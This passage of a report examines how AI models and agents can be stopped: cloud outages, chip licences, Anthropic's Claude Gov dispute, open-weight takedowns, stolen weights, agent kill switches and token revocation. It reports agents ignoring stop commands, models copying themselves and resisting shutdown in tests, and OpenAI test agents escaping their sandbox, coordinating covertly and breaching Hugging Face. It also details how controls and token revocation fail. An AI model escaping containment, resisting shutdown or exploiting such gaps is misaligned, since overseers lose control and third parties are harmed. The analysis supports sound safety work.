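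The outage also affected people who had never chosen to use Northern Virginia. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging app Signal stopped working and that Slack, Zoom and thousands of websites had trouble. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region could not use one common type of login to run queries on Amazon's data-analysis service, because the software checked those logins in Northern Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged.

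Servers that were already running when the trouble began kept working throughout, so a model loaded on one of them could have continued to run, even if some of its users couldn't reach it. When the management system lost contact with a physical server, AWS could not process changes to it, such as a shutdown, until the two reconnected. Customers also couldn't open a support case for almost three hours. Someone who tried to stop a model through Amazon's controls that night might have failed, so a plan that relies on those controls needs another way to reach the machines.

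Amazon repaired the original fault in under three hours, then needed most of a day to recover from its effects. A deliberate shutdown should be more orderly than this accident, and recovery might be faster. Still, officials who order a regional shutdown as a precaution, expecting to reverse it an hour later, could cause a much longer disruption.

### Off-switches built into chips

Another proposal is to build the off-switch into the chip. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a chip in 2024 that would need a valid operating licence to run. An authority could stop the chip by withholding the licence, without access to the building or its power supply. No such mechanism appears to be in use on commercial AI chips. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated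 attempts to get around them, and that countries would have to agree to put them in all cutting-edge chips. Barnett and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2025, giving hardware-based restrictions their lowest readiness rating, which they define as lacking even a working prototype. They rated data-centre controls as ready to implement. A licence would also apply to everything the chip runs, so the authority would still need to know which chips were running the dangerous model. Chips sold without the mechanism would keep working for as long as their owners could maintain them.

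## Copies outside the developer's control: customer-run, open-weight and stolen

When someone else has a model's weights and the chips to run them, the developer can't block requests at its gateway or router, because the requests don't pass through either. The holder may be a licensed customer, someone who downloaded an open-weight model, or a thief. A developer can sue a customer, but it may not know who downloaded a public model, and it may never learn of a theft.

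### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon produced unusually detailed evidence on whether a developer can switch off a model that a customer has already installed. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused on February 26, 2026. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

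The Pentagon warned in a filing, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior before or during military operations. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, also cited an episode in which one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

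Anthropic responded to the Pentagon's fears in an April filing, saying that it had no kill switch for a model the Pentagon had deployed and could not see how the Pentagon was using it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes evidence that Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and afterward can't access, alter or shut down the installed copy or read the prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic doesn't receive the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic therefore had only contractual promises that the Pentagon would avoid the two prohibited uses.

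Unlike Claude Gov, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene while someone is using it. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A government office that uses the commercial version therefore depends on the developer in a way that a Claude Gov user does not.

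The government later dropped its claim about a remote shutdown. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His declaration a week later discussed only the risk from new versions of the model, and government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern. Much of the technical evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector, who was not a neutral witness. But Anthropic's account is probably correct, because the Pentagon had the installed system and good reason to look for a back door, yet offered no evidence of one.

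The government also argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so each update is a newly trained model that replaces the old one. In principle, a developer could train a model to fail when given a particular phrase or date, and a test that didn't include the trigger would miss it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies do test each new version before approving it, using prompts that resemble real tasks, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. The government did not explain in its file why this testing would be inadequate. Judge Rita Lin also observed that many other suppliers of defense software could hide unwanted functions in an update.

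Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that the statute in her case was aimed at covert sabotage. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber." The dissenting judge thought the law covered deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

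Neither decision appears to rest on a finding that Anthropic could switch off an installed copy. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

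### How quickly the customer can stop

Only the customer's side can stop an installed model, and the same dispute gives some idea of how long customers take. Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on a Friday. That day the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, suspended all of Anthropic's models on USAi, an AI service it offers to other agencies. The government's personnel office announced an immediate block on Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access the following Tuesday, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week.

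These offices mostly had to block their employees' access to a service. The Pentagon had to remove Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work, and in early March it allowed up to 180 days for this. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

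The Pentagon also had to find all the copies. The appeals court's majority wrote that Hegseth had chosen a clean break rather than delay to investigate every contractor's possible uses of Claude. This suggests that the Pentagon did not have a complete list. In an emergency it could shut down the known copies the same day, but it would have to ask its contractors to be sure there were no others. The dispute doesn't show how long a full removal takes, because an injunction in March suspended Hegseth's directive and one of the two designations.

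### Licences, expiry dates and withheld updates

A developer that wants the power to stop an installed copy has to arrange this before delivery. The simplest way is a licence that requires the customer to stop using the model, and perhaps delete it, when the developer ends the agreement. Most companies would probably comply to avoid a lawsuit, but an uncooperative one could keep running the model while the case went through the courts.

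Licence terms are harder to enforce against a government. Before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Trump then threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during the six-month phase-out. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, but the threats show how a government might respond if a developer tried to withdraw a model immediately.

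The software that runs the model can require a digital key that expires after a set time, so the developer can stop the copy by not issuing the next key. On a network with no outside connection, someone has to carry each new key in. If keys last 90 days and the need to stop the model arises at a random moment, the developer will wait an average of 45 days, and at most 90, for the current key to expire. Keys that last one day would cut the wait to hours, but the model would also stop whenever a delivery was late.

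A determined customer can get around a simple expiring key. The weights are only numbers, so anyone who can copy the file can load it into software that doesn't check for a key. A customer who controls the machine may also be able to set its clock back. The developer can make this harder by encrypting the weights and using confidential computing, so that the chip decrypts them only while the key is valid. But an army has good reason to refuse any such mechanism, because it would give the developer the power over military operations that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting.

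Withholding updates doesn't stop an installed model. The copy keeps its capabilities and becomes less attractive only as its knowledge ages and competitors improve. This may give a developer some influence over a customer that always wants the newest model, but that influence takes months to build. If the installed model has a dangerous fault, withholding updates makes matters worse, because the customer needs the corrected version. The developer can offer one and urge the customer to install it, but can't force the customer to do so.

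### What removing a repository does

The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the leading open-weight models, on November 4, 2026. Developers usually publish weights in a repository, a collection of files on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. If Moonshot discovered a dangerous fault, it could delete its repository within minutes of deciding to. The site's owner could do the same without waiting for Moonshot.

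| Copy or user | Effect of removing the repository |
|---|---|
| A person who has not downloaded the model | Has to find another source |
| Software that downloads the weights each time it starts | Fails at the next start, unless it saved a copy |
| A server with the weights in memory | Keeps running |
| A company with the files in its own storage | Can keep starting new instances |
| Copies that other people have uploaded | Stay available until someone finds and removes each one |
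| A service that the developer runs itself | Keeps running until the developer switches it off |

Removal mainly makes it harder for new people to get the model. It is worth doing if few people have the model, or if the people likely to misuse it are not very skilled. It does much less after a month, when the people who most wanted the model have had time to save it.

Modified versions are harder to find than exact copies. A site can find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each file it holds and searching for matches. But people often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, or train it further for a particular task, and either change gives the file a new fingerprint. Many uploaders state which model they started from, which helps a site find their versions, but someone who wants to avoid a takedown can omit that label and choose a new name.

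Download counts don't measure how many copies exist. One company may download a model hundreds of times because its servers fetch the files whenever they restart, while another may download it once and copy it to thousands of machines. The site's count also omits copies that people exchange privately.

Sending a copy of a model takes little time compared with most decisions to remove one. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can send a 500-gigabyte file in about 67 minutes, so it could have sent the file more than 600 times in the 31 days after November 4. If a site took a day to decide whether to remove the file, each such connection could have sent another 21 copies in that time.

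The developer may also have given up any legal right to recall the model. Many open-weight models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, whose terms make the copyright permission perpetual and irrevocable. A developer can set stricter terms, and established companies will generally respect them, but it can sue only users it can identify. SB 1047 reflected this limit by applying its shutdown duty only to copies the developer controlled.

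Deleting the repository also removes the place where users would look for a warning or a corrected version. The developer may do better to take down the weights but leave the page up, with an explanation of the fault and instructions for replacing the model. Companies that run the model for legitimate purposes would then have a reason to switch it off.

A takedown could still greatly reduce ordinary use, because many people reach open-weight models through companies that run them on rented servers. Those companies can remove a model from their services as quickly as a developer can withdraw its own. If most users depend on a few such companies, those few could end most of the use. The remaining copies would belong to people with their own machines, including those with the strongest reasons to ignore a warning.

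Controls before publication are more dependable. Barnett and colleagues gave their highest rating for technical readiness to limits on releasing dangerous models, since a government needs no new technology to impose them. They gave their lowest rating to models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. Until such models exist, other people can retrain an open-weight model to comply with harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

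### Stolen copies

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the developer's service continues as usual. The developer may learn of the theft only from its security logs, a tip, or the appearance of the weights online. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model remained easy to find.

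After a theft, a developer can close the security hole and cancel any credentials the thief used. This may prevent a second theft, but it doesn't affect the stolen copy, which only the thief, or whoever supplies the thief's machines or power, can switch off. If the thief rents servers, the developer can ask cloud companies for help, although they often can't tell which model a customer is running. If the machines are in a country that won't cooperate, the developer may have no practical way to stop the copy.

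No public case reliably shows how long it would take to stop a frontier model running on stolen weights. Most of that time would probably go to detection and to finding the machines. Shutting down a server takes minutes, but an investigation could take months and might find only one of several copies.

Prevention therefore matters much more here than for a hosted model. The size of the weights helps the developer to some extent. If the machines that store them can send out only one megabit per second, transferring 500 gigabytes takes about 46 days, which gives security staff time to notice. This works only if the limit covers every route out of the building, because an employee with physical access could carry the same file out on a pocket-sized drive.

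Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of weight protection as medium, meaning that it still needs significant work before developers can rely on it. They gave their lowest rating to the idea of making models run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen file would be useless without the right machines.

### Copies a model makes of itself

Some AI models have copied themselves to other machines in controlled tests. How hard it would be to stop such a copy depends on what the model copied.

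An agent could copy its program, instructions and notes to a new server but keep sending its requests to a hosted model. The developer could still stop the agent at the gateway if it recognized the new account. An agent that copied the weights would no longer need the developer's service, and the developer would be in the same position as after a theft.

A hosted model doesn't normally have access to its own weights unless it breaks into the developer's storage or someone gives it access. An agent running on an open-weight model can download the weights from the public repository. Self-made copies that escape their operator's control therefore seem more likely to begin with open-weight models than with the closed models of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, even if the closed models are more capable.

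A copy of this kind could also be harder to stop than one run by a thief. Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system could act strategically to avoid interruption. If an agent can rent servers and start new instances, shutting down one machine may only prompt it to start another. The people trying to stop it would also have to cut off its money and credentials.

### What a copy needs to run

Whoever holds the weights still needs hardware to run them. AI models normally run on accelerators, which are chips with a limited amount of very fast memory. The weights have to fit in that memory for the model to run at full speed.

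Consider a model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, was about this size. If each parameter takes up four bits, the calculation is:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 GB

500 GB ÷ 80 GB per accelerator = 6.25, so at least 7 accelerators

The result depends on how precisely the file stores each parameter. Lower precision makes the file smaller but, past some point, also makes the model less capable.

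| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | Fewest 80 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | 7 |
| 100 billion parameters | 4 | 50 GB | 1 |
| 30 billion parameters | 4 | 15 GB | 1 |

These figures cover only the weights, but the model also needs working memory for the text of each session. A standard server has eight accelerators. At 80 GB each, they provide 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB after loading the 500 GB model. If each token of text takes 100 kilobytes of working memory, a coding agent's request of 27,000 tokens, the average given earlier, would need 2.7 GB. The server could hold about 50 such requests at once, so a single stolen copy could run dozens of agents on it.

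A server like this can draw around ten kilowatts, needs a lot of cooling and costs far more than a personal computer. The model can't run at full speed on a phone or an ordinary laptop. Investigators looking for a copy can concentrate on data centers, rented servers, universities and companies that have bought suitable machines. This narrows the search, but servers of this kind also run a great deal of legitimate work.

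The cost of computing won't stop a well-funded group from running a copy. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each accelerator, eight of them cost $16 an hour, or about $140,000 for a year of continuous use. A criminal group could cover this with money it made using the model, and an AI agent could cover it by earning or stealing money.

Newer hardware also reduces the number of chips needed to run a copy. Accelerators with 192 GB of memory are already on sale, and three of them can hold the 500 GB model. With 288 GB each, two are enough. As data centers replace older accelerators, these become available second-hand, so the number of places where a copy could run keeps growing.

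The model can run without accelerators if its user accepts lower speed. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion, so at four bits per parameter it reads about 16 GB per token. A server with enough ordinary memory to hold the whole model and a memory bandwidth of 400 GB per second could in theory produce 25 tokens per second. Real speeds would be lower, but might still be enough for one patient user or a single agent. A slow copy therefore doesn't need the minimum of seven accelerators and can run on equipment that nobody is likely to monitor.

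Smaller derivatives weaken the limit further. Anyone with access to a large model can use its answers to train a smaller one, a process called distillation. The smaller model usually loses some ability, but it may keep most of what matters for a particular task. Stored at four bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB and fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. If a model of that size could do serious harm, investigators would have to search people's homes for copies.

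Barnett and colleagues hoped that a halt could leave consumer computers alone, except where advanced models had already spread or dangerous uses needed very little computing power. They gave the monitoring of consumer hardware a low readiness rating. Governments could more easily track large AI chips from the manufacturer to the data center, and Barnett and colleagues rated this as technically ready. They urged governments to begin soon, because delay will make tracking harder.

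## Stopping agents that keep working on their own

Most companies that use AI agents don't hold model weights or own accelerators. They run a program that sends requests to somebody else's model. If the developer withdraws that model, the company still has the rest of the agent, which may be working again within seconds on a different model.

### The parts of a persistent agent

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. At eight each morning a scheduler, ordinary software that starts programs at set times, starts the agent's program. The program reads a file of notes from earlier days, collects new invoices from an email account, and sends both to a model. The model replies with a request to pay a particular invoice. The program makes the payment using a credential for the company's bank, adds the result to its record, and prompts the model for the next step. When no invoices are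 left, the program saves its notes and exits.

The model supplies only the replies. The notes, schedule, credentials and code belong to the operator, the person or company that runs the agent. If the model becomes unavailable at noon, the program gets an error and may fail, but the scheduler will start it again the next morning. If the model is available again by then, the agent continues from its notes, whether or not anyone has fixed the problem.

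Many programs don't wait that long, because operators often give them a list of models to try in order in case one has an outage. Each request carries the record of the task so far, so the second model can take over halfway through. This defeats the purpose of withdrawing a model to stop what the agent was doing. If someone hid a malicious instruction in an email and the agent copied it into its notes, the replacement model will receive those notes and may follow the instruction too.

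An operator can control which models each of its agents may use by sending all their requests through one gateway. MuleSoft sells a gateway that holds the real credentials for the model providers, so the agents' code doesn't contain them. The operator can then cut off an agent's access without changing its program. The developer of a withdrawn model has no such control over what its customers switch to.

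### Where someone can halt an agent

| Place | Who controls it | What may continue after a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The developer or cloud host; the operator, if it uses a gateway | The program, with another model; actions the model has already requested |
| The program and its schedule | The operator, or the cloud company whose servers it rents | Work already passed to other services; a copy that restarts elsewhere |
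| Credentials | The operator's identity administrator, or the service that issued them | Access under tokens already issued; separate credentials given to sub-agents |
| Tools | The operator, or the company that supplies the tool | The same work through a different tool |
| The services the agent acts on | The bank, email provider or other company that runs each one | Actions at every other service |

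Cutting off a tool disrupts the agent's other work the least, but Perez warns that the program may retry or substitute another tool. An agent that loses its email tool could still send messages through a web browser. The bank in the earlier example can reject a payment whatever model or program is behind it, but the bank sees only its own transactions and may not know that an agent is making them.

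A large company has the broadest control over its agents through their credentials. Many companies use Microsoft's Entra to decide which people and programs may log in. An administrator can use Entra to disable a single agent, or to disable all the agents that share a template, called a blueprint. Microsoft's *Agent identities* gives the example of regional sales teams that each run a copy of the same assistant, where an administrator can disable every copy at once. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, a separate policy can block every agent identity in the company.

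That policy can miss agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools, because they may have ordinary application identities instead of agent identities. Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build new agents under application identities, which makes them harder to distinguish from other software.

In an emergency, disabling an agent's identity is better than deleting it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate suspended and retired states, so that investigators keep the records they need. Deletion can also be slow. After an administrator deletes a blueprint, the clean-up of its agents' identities can lag by hours or days, according to Microsoft's *Agent identity deletion*.

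### When a stop command fails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. She had connected it to her email inbox and told it to ask before acting, but it began deleting emails without asking. Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Compaction shortens the record of a long session to fit within the model's limits.

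Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it did not. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it, according to her post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent stopped only when she ended all its processes there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete them. Both accounts appear to rest on what Yue reported.

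A typed command to stop is more text for the model. The program may not pass it on until the current step ends, and the model may not act on it. Ending the process works regardless of what the model produces. Yue could do this because she had the machine at home and knew which one it was. If the agent had been on a rented server that restarts failed programs automatically, she would also have had to turn off the restarts. Some models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests, as Perez recounts, so a dependable stop has to work whether or not the model follows instructions.

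Controls designed to stop agents can fail too. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code with controls for cancelling a run, setting a time limit or waiting for a person's approval. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The test programs, which contained no AI model, compared when an action took effect with when the framework reported a stop.

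In all five frameworks written in Python, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. This happened when the action ran on a worker thread, a parallel strand of the program that the cancellation didn't interrupt. Three of the five cancelled cleanly when the same action ran in a form the framework could interrupt, but the two cases look the same to the operator who cancels the run.

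The approval controls had a more serious fault. Five of the six frameworks can wait for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, another action from the same step ran during the wait, so rejecting the plan came too late to stop it. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the wait, while actions in later steps were correctly held.

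It is less clear how often this happens in practice. When Khan connected real models to the frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs produced the fault. On more natural tasks, the models usually made changes one at a time, so the fault didn't appear. Khan also collected 13 public reports from users whose agents had repeated actions or continued after cancellation. These reports show that the failures occur outside the laboratory, but not how often.

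*Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in current agent software and finds that stopping work already under way mostly depends on the running code responding to a stop request. Only ending the process forces a stop, and that does not end work the agent has handed to other machines.

### How long access lasts after someone cancels it

Disabling an agent's identity doesn't necessarily end its access at once. When the agent logs in, the identity system gives it an access token, a signed digital pass that lists what the agent may do and when the pass expires. The agent presents this token to each service it uses. In most cases, the service checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the identity system, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Disabling the identity prevents the agent from getting a new token, but the current one still works.

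Entra's tokens last an hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which acts once every 10 seconds. An administrator disables them all at a moment when their tokens are spread evenly through their 60-minute life. Some tokens have a few seconds left and others almost the full hour, so the average is 30 minutes:

30 minutes = 1,800 seconds

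1,800 seconds ÷ 10 seconds per action = 180 further actions per agent

180 actions × 1,000 agents = 180,000 further actions

Three-quarters of these come in the first half hour, when most of the tokens are still valid.

Now suppose that every service checks with the identity system at each call that the token is still valid, and that a cancellation takes five seconds to take effect. Each agent completes half an action on average in that time, or 500 in total. Checking at every call prevents more than 99% of the further actions.

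Checking tokens before each action means 360,000 checks an hour for 1,000 agents, and each check slightly delays the action. If the checking system fails, the services must either turn away every agent or accept tokens without checking them. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the delay as acceptable in most cases. It also considers tokens that last about five minutes, which would need 12,000 renewals an hour and allow about 15,000 further actions before they expired.

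Microsoft offers a compromise called continuous access evaluation, in which the identity system notifies services when, for example, an administrator disables an account. Microsoft aims for this to work almost immediately but says it can take up to 15 minutes. In 15 minutes, the 1,000 agents would take about 90,000 more actions. Microsoft also lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, because it relies on the notices to end access early. If a notice failed to arrive, an agent could in principle keep its access for more than a day.

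The feature began with Microsoft's email, chat and document services, and the events that trigger a notice mostly concern user accounts. An operator should therefore test whether the feature works for its agents. Microsoft says that without the feature, deleting an account in Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, could take up to an hour to have any effect.

A token can also expire after a set number of actions. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) argues that this suits AI agents better than a time limit, because the number of actions an agent can take after revocation no longer depends on its speed. The table applies each rule to the same 1,000 agents, and to agents that work 100 times as fast.

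| Rule | Further actions at one every 10 seconds | Further actions at 10 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens last 60 minutes, with no later check | 180,000 | 18,000,000 |
| Services receive a notice after 15 minutes | 90,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Tokens last 50 actions | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Tokens last 5 minutes | 15,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Services check every call, with a 5-second delay | 500 | 50,000 |

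The limit of 50 actions works better than every other rule for fast agents, but is less effective for slow ones. Parakhin's simulations support this. In one scenario with fast agents, tokens that expired by time allowed 6,000 unauthorized operations, while tokens limited to 50 operations allowed 50. The simulations checked the arithmetic of each rule but did not test a working identity system. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so if an agent has given credentials to 20 sub-agents, they could perform 20 times as many operations.

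Sub-agents generally make access harder to revoke. Some systems let an agent create a more limited token for a sub-agent without contacting the identity system, which then has no record of it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revoking such chains of tokens a largely unsolved problem. None of these rules helps if the operator gave the agent a person's password or a key that never expires, because someone then has to find and change the password or key itself.

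### What agent kill switches do

Several companies now sell products that they say can stop an agent on command. MuleSoft released its Agent Kill Switch for general use in 2026. It claims that a stop takes effect immediately, that the agent can't get around it by retrying or taking another route, and that an operator can reverse it with one command. Axios quotes the company as saying that the stop holds "even if the agent tries to evade it."

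MuleSoft announced that its kill switch would block an agent at once across every model proxy (the gateway's entry point to a model). According to its instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the kill switch works only with gateways that customers manage themselves, and only on proxies where the customer has applied it, which has to be done separately for each one. The customer also has to register each agent and give it an identity that the gateway can verify. An agent that calls a model directly, without using the gateway, would not be blocked.

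The product also flags agents that behave suspiciously, but a person has to review each case before the agent loses access. This keeps false alarms from cutting off agents that are working properly. It also means that an agent that goes wrong outside working hours may keep running until someone reviews the case, however fast the block itself is.

The product's instructions describe blocking the agent's access to models, and the announcement says it also blocks traffic with other agents. Axios reported that the product blocks the credentials an agent needs as well, but the instructions don't describe cancelling a token the agent already holds for a bank or a database. An agent can't get new decisions without a model, so most agents should stop soon after finishing the actions already requested.

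MuleSoft supports these claims by describing how the product works, but gives no test results. A customer can check some of the claims by stopping a harmless agent and watching what continues, a rehearsal MuleSoft recommends.

Other products use the same name for something different. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that detects when a trigger keeps starting an agent on the same records, and can disable that trigger. The feature mainly saves customers from paying for useless work. Another ServiceNow post describes manual ways to stop agents, for customers who could not wait a month or two for its AI Kill Switch. The quickest was to open a menu beside the running task and choose "Cancel."

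The stronger test evidence comes from a research tool Khan built, a gate between an agent and the services it acts on that holds or rejects each action before it takes effect. In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks and delayed each change by about a millisecond. It works only if every action passes through it, and Khan both designed and tested it. The gate can also catch actions that the model requested before the stop, which cutting off the model cannot do.

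### Unfinished work

An abrupt stop can leave a task in a worse state than finishing it or never starting it. If an agent moving customer records to a new database deletes some old copies before writing the new ones, a stop in between could lose those records. If an agent transfers money through two accounts, a stop after the first payment leaves the money short of its destination. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the chemical release that the shutdown is meant to prevent. Plant operators therefore shut down in a fixed order.

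Pausing an agent between steps can reduce the damage. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that freezes an agent at the end of its current step and numbers each version of its instructions. If the operator changes the instructions during the pause, the system discards any action the model proposed under the old version. It can't recall an action it has already sent. Waiting for the end of a step is also the wrong choice if the step itself does the harm, as when an agent is emptying an inbox. Ending the process immediately, as Yue did, limits the loss even if it leaves the step half-finished.

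Restarting an agent is also risky. Many frameworks save the agent's state at intervals so that an operator can return it to an earlier point, but *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that this doesn't restore payment systems, mailboxes or databases. An agent restored to its state at 10:00 may have notes that list an invoice as unpaid, although the bank paid it at 10:05. Khan found that both versions of LangGraph repeated work from before an approval request when the agent resumed, so a supplier could receive the same payment twice. MuleSoft's promise to restore an agent to its exact earlier state therefore solves only part of the problem.

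To undo an agent's actions, the operator needs a reverse action for each one, such as a refund for a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes these reverse actions in its design for rolling an agent back, but they have to exist before the rollback. A company can usually reverse an order and sometimes a payment, but it can't undo the effect of an email that a customer has already read.

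Sub-agents make it harder to know when the work has ended. An agent can pass part of its task to sub-agents on other companies' machines, and they may keep working after the original agent stops. *Airlock* found no command for cancelling all tasks at once in A2A, a common protocol for communication between agents, so an operator has to list and cancel the tasks on each server. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that whoever stops an agent needs a reliable record of everything it has started or delegated. An operator without such a record will have to reconstruct it from logs while the sub-agents are still working.

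*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of how an operator can be misled into thinking a task has stopped. An agent reserves something with an outside provider and queues a message asking a remote worker to complete the purchase. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its program has ended. All three steps succeed, but the worker can still complete the purchase because the message remains in the queue. Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but it could also interrupt legitimate work for somebody else.

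Zhu and Wang propose that each provider refuse anything that relies on the cancelled permission, while allowing work under other permissions to continue. In their small simulated tests, a scheduled action still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only stopped new permissions. It failed when the provider also refused it. The method requires every provider to cooperate and to account for messages in transit, so it would be hard to introduce across many companies. If any provider can't confirm whether work remains, the system reports the result as indeterminate, however long the operator has waited.

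## How long OpenAI took to stop its own agents in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI owned the models, operated the agents and controlled the machines they started from, so it could stop them without asking anyone. It later published a log of the main events, many timed to the minute, which is probably the best public record of how long it takes to stop a large group of agents.

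The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that protect its public service. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment with no internet access.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 records of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of these joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so stopping only the attackers would have required identifying them first. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not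 plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

### Warnings before the attack

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next incident did not know how significant this was.

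On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using an internal software store to pass messages and move through the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The company doesn't give their reasons. They may have thought that agents in a hacking test were only doing what the test required.

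The agents then used the store so heavily that it failed late on July 4. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on July 5 (all times are UTC) and found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the store offline that day and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 on July 6, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet again.

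The July 5 shutdown removed the store and the credentials but left the research model unchanged. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, and new agents running on it soon found other ways to do both. The company had restarted the tests before it understood what the earlier agents had been doing.

### How Hugging Face cut the agents off

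The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday, July 11. They were running their own commands there by 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

Several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts, but nobody gave them high enough priority or connected them while the attack was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. After the security team had cut the agents' network access, their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, almost 58 hours after the first data left.

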